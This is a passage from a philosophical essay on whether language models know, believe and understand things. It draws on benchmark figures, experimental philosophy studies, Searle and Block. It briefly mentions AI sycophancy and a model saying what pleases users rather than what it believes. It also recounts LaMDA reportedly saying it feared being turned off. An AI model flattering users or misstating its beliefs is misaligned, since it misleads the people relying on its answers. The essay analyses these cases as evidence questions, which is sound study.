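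In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had answered 67.2 per cent of the questions correctly, the highest figure up to then. It had tried to answer 72.6 per cent of the questions it didn't get right. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 per cent right and has a net score of 67, which implies that it gets about 12 per cent wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9 per cent. When it commits to an answer, it is right about 87 per cent of the time. But when it doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than not. The best versions of Gemini 4 give a wrong answer in only 4 per cent of such cases. The next best result, 8 per cent, is from LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, which suggests that a model can know little and still avoid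 making things up if it often declines to answer.

OpenAI publishes lower rates from its own testing. According to Fortune (2026), the company's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave hallucination rates of 4.2 per cent for the new model and 12.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours, OpenAI changed these to 2 and 9.4 per cent. Both pairs of figures show a large improvement, but the size of the correction is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

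Counting only correct answers can hide differences between models. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each correctly described 38.8 per cent of the things it asked about. Llama made up descriptions for 30 per cent and declined to answer the rest, whereas Gemma made up 58.7 per cent and hardly ever declined. As a result, about 56 per cent of the descriptions Llama gave were right, compared with about 40 per cent of Gemma's.

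A related question is whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about nine times out of ten when it is 90 per cent sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right, partly because human feedback rewards confident answers. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites an earlier finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. These findings are compatible, since a model might assign sensible probabilities to a few given options and still sound overconfident in conversation.

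Whether a model declines to answer is a cruder measure of its confidence than a stated percentage, but it is easier to score. In *Know2Guess* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B declined 92 per cent of the questions it should have declined and only 6 per cent of those it should have answered. The older Llama-3-8B declined 11 per cent of the questions it should have declined. When a model like that sounds confident, its tone is little evidence that it knows the answer. One can test a model by asking it for the capital of a country that doesn't exist. If it readily names one, its equally confident answer that Paris is the capital of France is weaker evidence of knowledge than the same answer from a model that says there is no such country.

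## From knowledge to belief

The next link in Cappelen and Dever's chain is that if a model knows that Paris is the capital of France, it also believes this. Hofweber and colleagues consider this step on its own and call it the easiest way to argue that language models have beliefs. The argument is that models reliably answer many questions correctly, so it is natural to say that they know the answers. Almost all philosophers accept that knowing something requires believing it, so it follows that models have beliefs.

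Hofweber and colleagues think this argument is too simple, partly because a model might only carry information, as tracks in the snow do. Another reason is that something inside the model might represent Paris as the capital of France without being a belief.

### Representing something without believing it

A man who daydreams that he is the head chef of a French restaurant represents himself as a chef, but his daydream isn't defective for being false. If he believed he was the head chef, his belief would be defective because it was false, even if it made him more confident in the kitchen. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.

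In their view, pretraining sets a different standard, by which a state works properly if it helps the network predict text, whether or not the state is true. Suppose a pretrained network is continuing a novel in which the French government has fled to Lyon. "Lyon" is then a good continuation of "The capital of France was now", and nothing has gone wrong inside the network. The argument also applies to a network that has built a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they work, because a simplified, false model might predict the text more efficiently than an accurate one.

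Besides post-training in which raters reward truthful answers, Hofweber and colleagues mention two ways a model's states could acquire truth as their standard. Engineers could connect the model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of the camera, or train it on text chosen because it is true. Text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are for. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can only reward what they think is true and that a camera only captures how things look, but a similar doubt arises about human eyesight.

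The argument about pretraining may also count against human beliefs. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and had children, whether or not their beliefs were true, and some false beliefs, such as an inflated opinion of oneself, may have been useful. Human beliefs can still have truth as their standard, presumably because being right usually made them useful. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text, in which case training selects for it. This objection matters less for chat assistants, since Hofweber and colleagues accept that suitably trained ones may well have beliefs.

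### The examinee who thought he was guessing

Some philosophers deny that knowing something requires believing it. In 1966 Colin Radford described a student, Jean, who is sure that he knows no English history. When someone quizzes him, he feels that he is guessing, but he correctly says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 and gets several other dates right. When he learns how well he has done, he concludes that he must know some history after all. Radford thought that Jean had known the date without believing it.

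Most philosophers disagreed, or said, like David Armstrong, that the case was too unclear to test a theory. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, put the question to people who weren't philosophers. They wrote five stories and gave questionnaires to passers-by on a university campus in Wisconsin. Each person read one story and said either whether the character knew a certain fact or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

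In their version of Radford's case, Kate has studied the date of the queen's death many times and recited it to a friend a few hours before the exam. She reaches the last question just as the teacher announces that one minute is left. She panics, can't remember the date and writes "1603" as a guess.

| Character | Situation | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|---|
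| Kate | Writes the right date but thinks she is guessing | 87% | 37% |
| Ben | Absent-mindedly drives towards a bridge, having read that it is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet | Says that athletes are as capable as her other students but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie | Shouts in fear when a friend turns on a tap, after a film in which aliens fly out of taps | 83% | 30% |
| Tim | Insists that his wife is faithful, despite overwhelming evidence of her affair | 87% | 67% |

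Across the five stories, 77 per cent of answers attributed knowledge and 41 per cent attributed belief. The differences for Ben and Tim were too small to be statistically significant.

People don't seem to have avoided "believes" only because "knows" says more. When Kate wrote the wrong date, 1613, she couldn't have known it, yet only 27 per cent said that she believed it. But 77 per cent said Kate "thinks" the queen died in 1603, which is more awkward because philosophers usually treat thinking that something is so as believing it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that some people took "thinks" to mean "guesses" or "suspects".

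Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the main results by treating knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency. A juggler may be able to keep six balls in the air but drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Juliet can use what she has learned about her students' abilities, but she seldom does. They allow that such characters may be in between believing and not believing, as a man with thinning hair may be in between bald and not bald.

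Juliet's case fits the problem with chatbots better than Kate's does. Chatbots seldom sound as if they are guessing when asked for the capital of France. But a chatbot might answer "Paris" and then suggest hotels in Lyon when the user asks it to plan a weekend in the French capital. Such a chatbot could produce the right answer but would lack a steady tendency to use it.

### Information that panic hides

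Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, reply that Kate does believe the queen died in 1603. They distinguish occurrent belief, a thought someone is consciously endorsing, from dispositional belief, information that is available to the mind. Knowledge can't require occurrent belief, because people still know that 7 + 5 = 12 when they are asleep. Kate still has the date in her memory, and it presumably guided her when she wrote it down. Her panic only masks her disposition to endorse it, much as packaging can keep a glass from breaking while the glass remains fragile.

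Rose and Schaffer first repeated the experiment about Kate, this time asking each participant about both knowledge and belief. Just over half said she knew the date but didn't believe it, which strengthened the case against their view. They then asked whether she still believed it, and explained that belief here meant having the date stored in memory, whether or not she could recall it. With this wording, 61 per cent said she both knew and believed it.

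The new question comes close to telling people to count stored information as belief, so their agreement doesn't show that they ordinarily use the word that way. Rose and Schaffer recognised this problem and tried other methods. In one, they added Dave, who had studied as hard as Kate but was sleeping through the exam. They asked about Dave first, and 83 per cent said that he believed the date. They then asked the plain question about Kate, and 47 per cent said that she both knew and believed it, the most common response. About a fifth still said that she knew the date but didn't believe it. The experiments therefore support a sense of "believe" in which Kate believes the date, but some people evidently don't have that sense in mind.

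Rose and Schaffer treat Juliet differently, because no passing panic masks her belief. They think she has conflicting beliefs, and that disapproval of her prejudice affects people's answers. They replaced her with an absent-minded professor who thinks on reflection that it is Saturday but behaves as if it were Wednesday. The largest group, 37 per cent, said that he neither knew nor believed that it was Saturday. If people judged a model the same way, a conflict between what it says and what it does would count against its having knowledge as well as belief.

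### A dog that does arithmetic

*God Knows (But does God Believe?)* (Murray, Sytsma and Livengood, 2012) added four studies to the case against the principle that knowing something requires believing it. The characters in the studies included God, a cash register and Cassie, a border collie who barks four times when someone asks her what 2 + 2 is. *Belief through Thick and Thin* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, 2015) reports that 28 per cent of participants said that Cassie knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but doesn't believe it. Among those who credited her with knowledge, 53 per cent didn't credit her with belief.

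Panic can't explain this result, because nothing stops Cassie from giving the answer. Murray and colleagues suggest that belief requires conviction, or mental assent, whereas knowledge does not. If they are right, people might well say a chatbot knows the capital of France but hesitate to say it believes anything. But participants may have used "knows" loosely, as people do when they say a thermostat knows the room is cold. Cassie could also have learned to bark until her owner looks pleased, in which case she neither knows nor believes anything about addition.

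Murray and colleagues found an even larger gap for a human character, Karen. Her parents taught her at home that the earth is at the centre of the universe, and she still holds that it doesn't go round the sun. In a university physics exam, she marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true. Of the participants, 46 per cent said that Karen knows that the earth goes round the sun but doesn't believe it.

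Buckwalter and colleagues explain such answers by distinguishing two kinds of belief. Having a thin belief means representing something as true and storing it as information. A thick belief requires more, such as welcoming the fact, openly affirming it, or pursuing plans that make sense if it is true. They hold that knowledge entails only thin belief, and that many participants had thick belief in mind.

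They tested this on 329 people. In one group that read the original story, 11 per cent said that Karen believes the earth goes round the sun, and 37 per cent said that she knows it without believing it. Another group read the same story but was asked whether Karen thinks so "at least on some level". In that group, 66 per cent said yes, and only 12 per cent said that she knows it without thinking so on some level. Buckwalter and colleagues consider anything under 15 per cent negligible, because 10 to 20 per cent of people in earlier studies said that someone knew a falsehood.

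A third group read an extra sentence in which Karen tells her friends that she can't deny the evidence from her class, and 61 per cent of them said that she believes the earth goes round the sun. The extra sentence also suggests that she has changed her mind, so this result doesn't show that "believe" has a thick sense. The phrase "at least on some level" raises a different problem, because it makes many claims easier to accept. When Buckwalter and colleagues added it to the question about knowledge too, the proportion who said that Karen knows rose from 47 to 80 per cent. Even so, only 8 per cent of people in that follow-up attributed knowledge without thin belief, which supports the principle that knowledge entails thin belief.

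### How confident does a believer have to be?

Belief might also not require much confidence. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in *Belief is Weak* (2016) that believing something only requires thinking it likely. People can say "I believe the shop is open, but I'm not sure" without seeming to contradict themselves. On this view, a model could believe that Paris is the capital of France without being certain.

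This kind of weakness is different from thinness. Kate has stored the date in memory but has no confidence in it, while someone betting on a horse may think it likely to win without having stored any information that it will. So Hawthorne and his colleagues' view doesn't show that Kate believes the date, although it makes it easier to attribute belief to anyone with moderate confidence.

Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure a model's confidence in a proposition p. They ask it "Is it the case that p?" and look at the probabilities it assigns to different replies. Let as(p) be the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes" or "indeed", and ds(p) the total probability of replies that disagree. The model's credence in p, or how strongly it believes p, is then

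cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

The division removes the effect of replies that avoid the question. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to agreeing that Paris is the capital of France, 0.01 to disagreeing and 0.09 to saying something else. Its credence is 0.90/0.91, or about 0.99. Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I'm quite sure" so that they can check separately whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence.

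The formula gives a number for any network that can continue a question, including purely pretrained ones, which Hofweber and colleagues think generally have no beliefs. So the number measures how strongly a model believes something only if the model has beliefs. They also say that the method fails for a model that can lie. A tendency to agree with users would distort its results too, because the model might then have high credence both that the capital is Paris and that it is Lyon.

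### A safe conclusion or an informative one

The distinction between thin and thick belief creates a dilemma for the argument that models have beliefs because they know things. If believing that Paris is the capital of France just means storing this as true, which is thin belief, then anything that knows it also believes it. But anyone who accepts that the model knows it has already accepted that the model has this thin belief, so the conclusion adds little. It doesn't settle whether the model will use the fact to plan a trip, or stick to it when a user insists that the capital is Lyon. Thick belief requires conviction or steady guidance of action. Concluding that models have thick beliefs would be more informative, but this doesn't follow from their knowing things, since Juliet may know that her athletes are capable without believing it in the thick sense.

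Thin belief still requires more than containing information. Shanahan points out that a model will complete a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong" and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring with "the Shire", though only the statement about Armstrong is true of the real world. A model that stores the Armstrong statement as true must treat it differently from the one about Frodo, for example by offering to find Armstrong's birthplace on a map but not Frodo's home. We therefore have to look at how the model uses the information to find out whether it has even a thin belief, but that use was supposed to be part of what distinguishes thick belief.

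Cappelen and Dever could accept that knowledge doesn't entail thick belief, since they claim only that knowledge is good evidence of it. That claim holds for people because most people who know something also rely on it, which is why Juliet's case is striking. We can't assume the same of models, so we have to check how consistently they act on the facts they state.

### What three theories of belief require

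Goldstein and Levinstein start from existing theories of belief and ask whether models satisfy them. Cappelen and Dever call this procedure the Reverse and advise against it, but it shows how much each theory requires of a model beyond answering "Paris".

According to dispositionalism, to believe that Paris is the capital of France is to be disposed to act, speak and reason as if it were. This includes being disposed to say "Paris" when asked, correct someone who says Lyon, infer that the French president probably works in Paris, and send letters for the French government there. A model that did all of these would fit the usual pattern well. One that gave the right answer but failed to do the rest would be an in-between case, like Juliet. Schwitzgebel's own version also includes dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised on learning that the capital has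 moved. By that standard, we couldn't tell from a model's behaviour alone whether it fits the whole pattern.

Representationalism requires an internal state that represents Paris as the capital and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models represent the world. They examine several conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation:

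- The states carry information about the world.
- They affect what the system does.
- They support something like ordinary reasoning.
- Their structure matches that of the things they represent, as a map's does.
- They arose through a process of selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models meet all five. For example, researchers have used states in the Llama-2 models to work out roughly where cities are.

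A map-like state isn't necessarily a belief. It might help the model answer "Paris" to a quiz question but have no effect when the model plans a journey. A representationalist would want the same information to guide both, along with the model's inferences about embassies and presidents. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find it easier than others to settle whether models have beliefs, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model, though they still have to work out what each state does.

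Interpretationism credits a system with whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour as rational, and doesn't require any particular internal state. Goldstein and Levinstein stress that beliefs and desires have to be attributed together. If a model says "Paris", we might suppose that it believes Paris is the capital of France and wants to inform the user. But the same reply would make sense if it believed the capital was Lyon and wanted to mislead the user. To exclude the second interpretation, we need to see what the model does in many other situations and whether its actions fit a stable set of goals.

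So the reply "Paris" is only a small part of the evidence needed for belief under any of these theories. A dispositionalist can attribute a belief on the basis of a wide range of suitable behaviour, whereas a representationalist also needs to know what produces that behaviour. For an interpretationist, the case for a belief depends partly on whether the model has desires. If interpretationism is true, it is therefore harder to accept Cappelen and Dever's argument for beliefs without also accepting it for goals.

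### Does belief need a world to check against?

Shanahan argues that a system can't have any beliefs about the world unless it can update them in the light of evidence from the world. Correct answers alone can't meet this requirement, however many a system gives. He thinks a bare language model fails it because the model only predicts which words will follow others. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. We can also know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", even though "Twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact.

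The example shows that knowing which word comes next isn't always knowing a fact about the world, but a network that has learned to predict words may have learned other things too. Shanahan's requirement about evidence is harder to answer. If France moved its capital to Lyon next week, a bare model would still answer "Paris" because it would have no access to news of the move. An assistant that searched the news could answer "Lyon".

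In 2022, Shanahan imagined a system that regularly consulted a reliable website and edited its language model to keep it accurate. He said it would be more tempting to credit this whole system with beliefs than the language model alone. He remained cautious even about such a system, because people learn to speak by living among other speakers in a world they share. That is a reason to expect differences from human belief, but it doesn't show that a system that checks its answers has no beliefs at all.

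Web search is now an ordinary feature of chat assistants, but they normally use it in a more limited way than Shanahan imagined. The search result becomes part of the conversation and affects the reply without changing the model's weights, so the assistant has to look up the capital again in a new conversation.

Some philosophers would say that a state that can't be revised isn't a belief. Helton reports in *The Revisability View of Belief* that many hold that beliefs must respond to evidence in some way. As Goldstein and Levinstein present Helton's argument, someone has a belief only if she ought to change it when she gets strong evidence against it, and she ought to change it only if she can. They reply that models change their answers within a conversation when they receive new information. They add that, on Helton's argument, models could have occurrent beliefs in the temporary activity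 that produces a reply, but no dispositional beliefs in their fixed weights.

That would be awkward for the argument from knowledge. Rose and Schaffer say that knowledge entails dispositional belief, so models without dispositional beliefs would know nothing. But the weights can also be described as disposing the model to answer "Paris" unless the conversation contains good evidence that the capital has moved. This disposition responds to evidence even though the weights never change. It responds properly only if the model changes its answer for a reliable news report and not for a user who keeps saying "Lyon".

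### Do agents settle the matter?

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. One doubt is whether a system that only produces text can act at all. They reply that a person who could only write would still have beliefs and desires, and that some models already control robots.

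Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments in which models played economic games. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take such adjustments as a sign that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. But the model's choices might shift with whatever came earlier in the conversation, so the adjustment is weak evidence of a stable goal.

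Coding agents provide better evidence. They use a language model to carry out long tasks with tools such as editors and web browsers. They break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when a test fails. By late 2026 they can often complete work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. It is natural to explain such an agent's actions by saying that it believed the fault was in one file, looked there, found that it was mistaken and tried another file. Such an agent also meets much of Shanahan's requirement, since test results come from outside the model and change what it does next.

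Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. Users set the agents' goals, and each session starts without memories of earlier ones. Several influences also shape an agent's behaviour, including its pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests, and these influences don't form a clear hierarchy of goals.

The source of an agent's goals seems the least important of these. An employee who checks the accounts because her manager told her to still has beliefs about the accounts. Lack of memory affects what an agent learned during yesterday's task, but not its information about the capital of France, because the same weights supply that information in every session. The mixture of influences is more serious. If a slight change in the instructions leads the agent to pursue different aims or rely on different information, a single set of beliefs and desires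 no longer explains its actions well.

Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. One possible response is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied replies, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. This second response allows the model to have stable beliefs, but it weakens the argument from answers, because if a model says what will please people, its saying "Paris" is weaker evidence that it believes Paris is the capital.

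An agent's actions can provide another kind of evidence. Someone could ask an agent to arrange a meeting in the French capital, without naming the city, and see where it books the room. If it chooses Paris, the information that Paris is the capital has guided an action as well as an answer. The evidence would be stronger if the agent still chose Paris when the request was worded differently, came from a different user, or arrived in the middle of a long, unrelated task.

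## The objection that answers alone are not enough evidence

An agent that books a meeting room in Paris does more than name the city, but a sceptic can still ask whether a system with no understanding would have done the same. She may mean that behaving as if one understands a question is different from understanding it, however good the behaviour is. Or she may mean that such behaviour is weak evidence of understanding in a language model, though it is good evidence in people. Cappelen and Dever have a good reply to the first claim, but it doesn't answer the second.

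### The man in the Chinese Room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate the hamburger, the program answers that he didn't, although the story doesn't include this fact. It can do this because it contains general information about restaurants. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story.

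Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines running the program by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which symbols to pass back. The batches are background information, a story and questions, and the symbols he passes back are answers, but he doesn't know this. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that Schank's computer doesn't understand the stories either, because it has nothing more than he has in the room.

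We can adapt the story to a language model by giving the man the network's weights and letting him do the arithmetic. For a network with 100 billion weights, each token takes roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions. At one operation per second, he would need more than 6,000 years to produce "Paris", and he would never find out that anyone had asked about France. We reach the same conclusion about the man as in the original story, but we also have reason to be wary of our intuitions, since nobody can picture the whole process.

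A common reply is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle thinks the system wouldn't either. But a part of a man can have a property that the man lacks, just as his heart may weigh 300 grams though he doesn't. So the story is better evidence that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about than that nothing in the room understands.

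Another reply is that the computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle says the camera would only give the man more symbols, and the man wouldn't know that some of the symbols he passed back were moving the robot's legs. If Searle is right, the fact that many of today's assistants can take in images doesn't show that they understand.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding. He accepts that machines can understand, because he thinks people are machines of a kind. But he thinks a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, perhaps with a different chemistry, and that no program can supply those. When critics ask how he knows that other people understand Chinese, if not from their behaviour, he replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that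 they do.

### A machine that looks up every reply

A year later, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He used "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, not cleverness. His counterexample is a machine that has this capacity but doesn't think.

English has a limited number of words, and people can type only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers writing out every such conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by choosing the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that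 begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can do this for an hour without a mistake.

Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he is good at chess.

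Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block starts from an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour of conversation, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

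Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its internal processing.

Searle's argument applies to every program, whereas Block thinks that a program might be intelligent if it worked in the right way. He says it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians think just because their minds work differently from ours. His argument requires only that one way of producing sensible replies, looking them up, doesn't involve thought. To use it against a language model, a sceptic has to show that the model resembles the look-up machine in the relevant way.

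### The knife and the mortuary

Cappelen and Dever can accept what Searle and Block say about the nature of understanding and intelligence, because they claim only that a model's answers are evidence that it understands. The mere possibility that this evidence is misleading gives us no reason to doubt it, just as it gives us no reason to doubt the evidence against Jones, whom we found standing over a corpse with a knife.

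They also advise philosophers to ignore the Chinese Room, arguing that a few theorists' reactions to an odd and sketchy story can't outweigh the judgements people have made in billions of real conversations. This reply is less convincing, because the two kinds of judgement are about different things. Searle uses the story to show that something can give good answers without understanding, and a user's judgement that ChatGPT understood her is no evidence that this is impossible.

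The comparison with Jones does answer someone who relies on mere possibility. But suppose we learn that the corpse is in a hospital mortuary and that Jones is a pathologist. People stand over corpses with knives there every working day, and hardly any of them have murdered anyone. The knife is now very weak evidence against Jones, because his job explains why he would be holding it whether or not he had killed anyone. This doesn't show that he is innocent, or that pathologists can't commit murder.

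A sceptic can say something similar about language models. People wrote the text a model learns from, and most of them understood their subject. Training adjusts the model until it produces similar text, so we might expect its answers to look like those of someone who understands, whether or not the model does.

Cappelen and Dever ask sceptics to identify a feature that minds require and models lack. That is reasonable to ask of a sceptic who claims that models have no minds, but too much to ask of one who says only that the answers are weak evidence. Similarly, we can discount a knife as evidence that a pathologist is a murderer without a theory of what makes someone a murderer. The second sceptic does need a reason to think that models would give such answers without understanding.

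Searle made a similar point about evidence. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to credit it with mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. We would stop doing so if we could explain its behaviour without them, for instance because we had found a man inside matching symbols according to rules.

### How likely are the answers without understanding?

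A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose we begin by giving a 10 per cent probability to the hypothesis that a model understands questions. Suppose also that a model that understands them has a 95 per cent chance of answering as well as today's models do. If p is the chance that a model would answer this well without understanding, Bayes's theorem gives

P(understands | answers) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + p × 0.90).

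The table shows the result for several values of p, along with the results for someone who begins at 50 per cent.

| Chance of such answers without understanding (p) | Result if we begin at 10% | Result if we begin at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 51% | 90% |
| 80% | 12% | 54% |
| 95% | 10% | 50% |

These illustrative numbers show that two people who agree about everything except p can reach opposite conclusions. The answers make understanding very likely if p is 1 per cent, but hardly change its probability if p is 80 per cent, even for someone who began with an open mind.

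The disagreement also affects the rest of the argument for belief. With three links at 90 per cent each, the minimum probability for the whole chain was about 73 per cent. If the probability that the model understood is 12 per cent instead of 90, that minimum falls to about 10 per cent (0.12 × 0.9 × 0.9).

More answers can make up for weak evidence if the answers are independent. If p is 80 per cent for each answer, 20 such answers would raise the probability of understanding from 10 to 78 per cent. But answers with a common cause aren't independent. If the training text gives all the capitals of Europe, a model that can repeat one of them without understanding can probably repeat the others, so the twentieth correct answer adds very little to the first.

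Nobody has a reliable way to measure p, but we can at least check that a method of assessing models isn't too generous. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) does this for consciousness, which is a different question from understanding. It applies several theoretical approaches to ELIZA, starting from a probability of one in six that the program is conscious, to find out whether the approaches that support consciousness in language models would also support it in any program that behaves a little like a person. The highest final probability is 0.03, so under every approach the evidence is at least six times as likely if ELIZA isn't conscious as if it is. But ELIZA is an easy case, and a method that passes this check may still be too generous to today's models.

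### Gaming and mimicry

One reason p might be high is what the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the gaming problem, in an essay on York University's news site YFile (2023). They begin with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that a language model called LaMDA was sentient, or capable of feeling. Its replies to him had included the statement that it was afraid of being turned off. When a person says this, it is evidence of fear, but LaMDA's training text contained many descriptions of feelings and a lot of information about which descriptions people find believable. A system that learns to write as people do will produce convincing reports of fear even if it feels nothing and has no intention to deceive.

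Gaming can affect facial expressions as well as words. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that registers pressure and makes the pained face a person typically would, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. Andrews and Birch contrast the robot with an octopus that nurses an injury. Octopuses haven't learned from human text which behaviour persuades us, so when they show many different signs of pain, the best explanation is that they feel it.

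Andrews and Birch say that a sign loses its evidential value if a system can game it. That is true only when the sign is just as likely without the feeling as with it. In the table, good answers still have a little evidential value if the chance of getting them without understanding is 80 per cent, and a lot if it is 10 per cent.

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) defend a related view in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. If an alien stepped out of a spaceship and greeted us, they think we should assume that it is conscious, because we would have to be inexplicably lucky if we were conscious and other beings with equally sophisticated behaviour were not. They think we shouldn't assume this about a robot that greets us in the same way if its makers designed it to imitate the outward signs of consciousness for an audience. The robot's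 greeting doesn't entitle us to conclude that it is conscious, though their argument doesn't rule out that it is.

This directly challenges the principle, which Grzankowski and colleagues endorse, that we should apply the same standards to machines as to people and animals. It also helps Adam, the atomist who accepts that Claude answered his question but not that Claude knows the answer. If he is accused of special pleading, he can reply that he treats the alien and the robot differently because of how they came to behave as they do, not because one of them is a machine.

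Both arguments are about consciousness, however, and they apply less well to understanding. A report of fear succeeds as an imitation if it sounds right, and nobody can check it against the fear itself. But we can check an answer about geography against the facts, and an answer that only sounds right will often be wrong. To be right about every country, an imitator would need a source of correct information and a way to find the part relevant to each question. It might still lack understanding, but it would have to do much more than the robotic patient does.

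The worry that a model is only mimicking people is more serious for some of its statements than for others. Phrases such as "I see what you mean" are very weak evidence of understanding, because people use them constantly and a model can easily learn where they go. A correct answer to a question unlike anything in the training text is harder to produce by imitation. Developers also train many recent models on mathematics and programming problems, and reward them for solutions that pass an automatic check. A model that learns to solve such problems is doing more than imitating how mathematicians write.

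### Does a model's training explain its answers away?

Grzankowski and colleagues use the term "etiological strategy" for attempts to discredit a model's apparent mental states by appealing to their causal history. According to one version, if training on human text fully explains why a model answers "Paris", we don't need to suppose that it understands the question. They argue that this works only if the explanation from training is incompatible with the explanation from understanding and better than it.

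They doubt that explaining behavior by its mechanism usually rules out explaining it by beliefs. We can explain why a woman took an umbrella by describing her neural activity, but she may also have taken it because she believed it would rain. Training a model to predict text also doesn't prevent it from learning to reason. To predict the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it helps to be able to draw the conclusion.

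This is a good reply to anyone who says that a model's training shows that it doesn't understand. But an explanation can weaken evidence for a claim without ruling the claim out. A pathologist's job explains why he has a knife, so the knife is weaker evidence that he is a murderer, even though he could be both. So even if training and understanding are compatible, a sceptic can still say that training makes p high.

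The lorry wets the pavement without causing any rain, but training might produce good answers by producing understanding, as schooling does in a child. If it does, the fact that the answers came from training doesn't weaken them as evidence. A sceptic needs to show that training can produce the same answers without producing understanding.

This matters for the other condition too. Grzankowski and colleagues complain that "it was trained to predict text" would explain any output, so we can't use it to predict what a model will do next. But if we suppose that a model understands something, we can predict that it will succeed at related tasks. One might object that the explanation from training also lets us predict that models will fail when someone changes the wording of a familiar problem. They reply that this prediction comes from a more specific hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial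 patterns. Training by itself is consistent with either superficial patterns or a general ability. They are right, so a sceptic who wants to defend a high value of p has to say what the model is doing instead of understanding.

Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for reports of conscious experience. They think that training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly fully explains why models produce such descriptions, and that this explanation competes with the explanation that the models are conscious. So they largely agree with Andrews and Birch about LaMDA's fear, though not about reasoning or belief.

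Another version of the etiological strategy is to argue that a model has the wrong kind of history for understanding. Bender and her colleagues argued in their paper on stochastic parrots that a model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model could still have learned to represent what people think and want, especially from training that uses people's preferences. They add that cognitive science isn't advanced enough for us to know which histories understanding requires. That uncertainty leaves open whether models understand, but it doesn't justify a low value of p.

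### Questions that nobody had answered before

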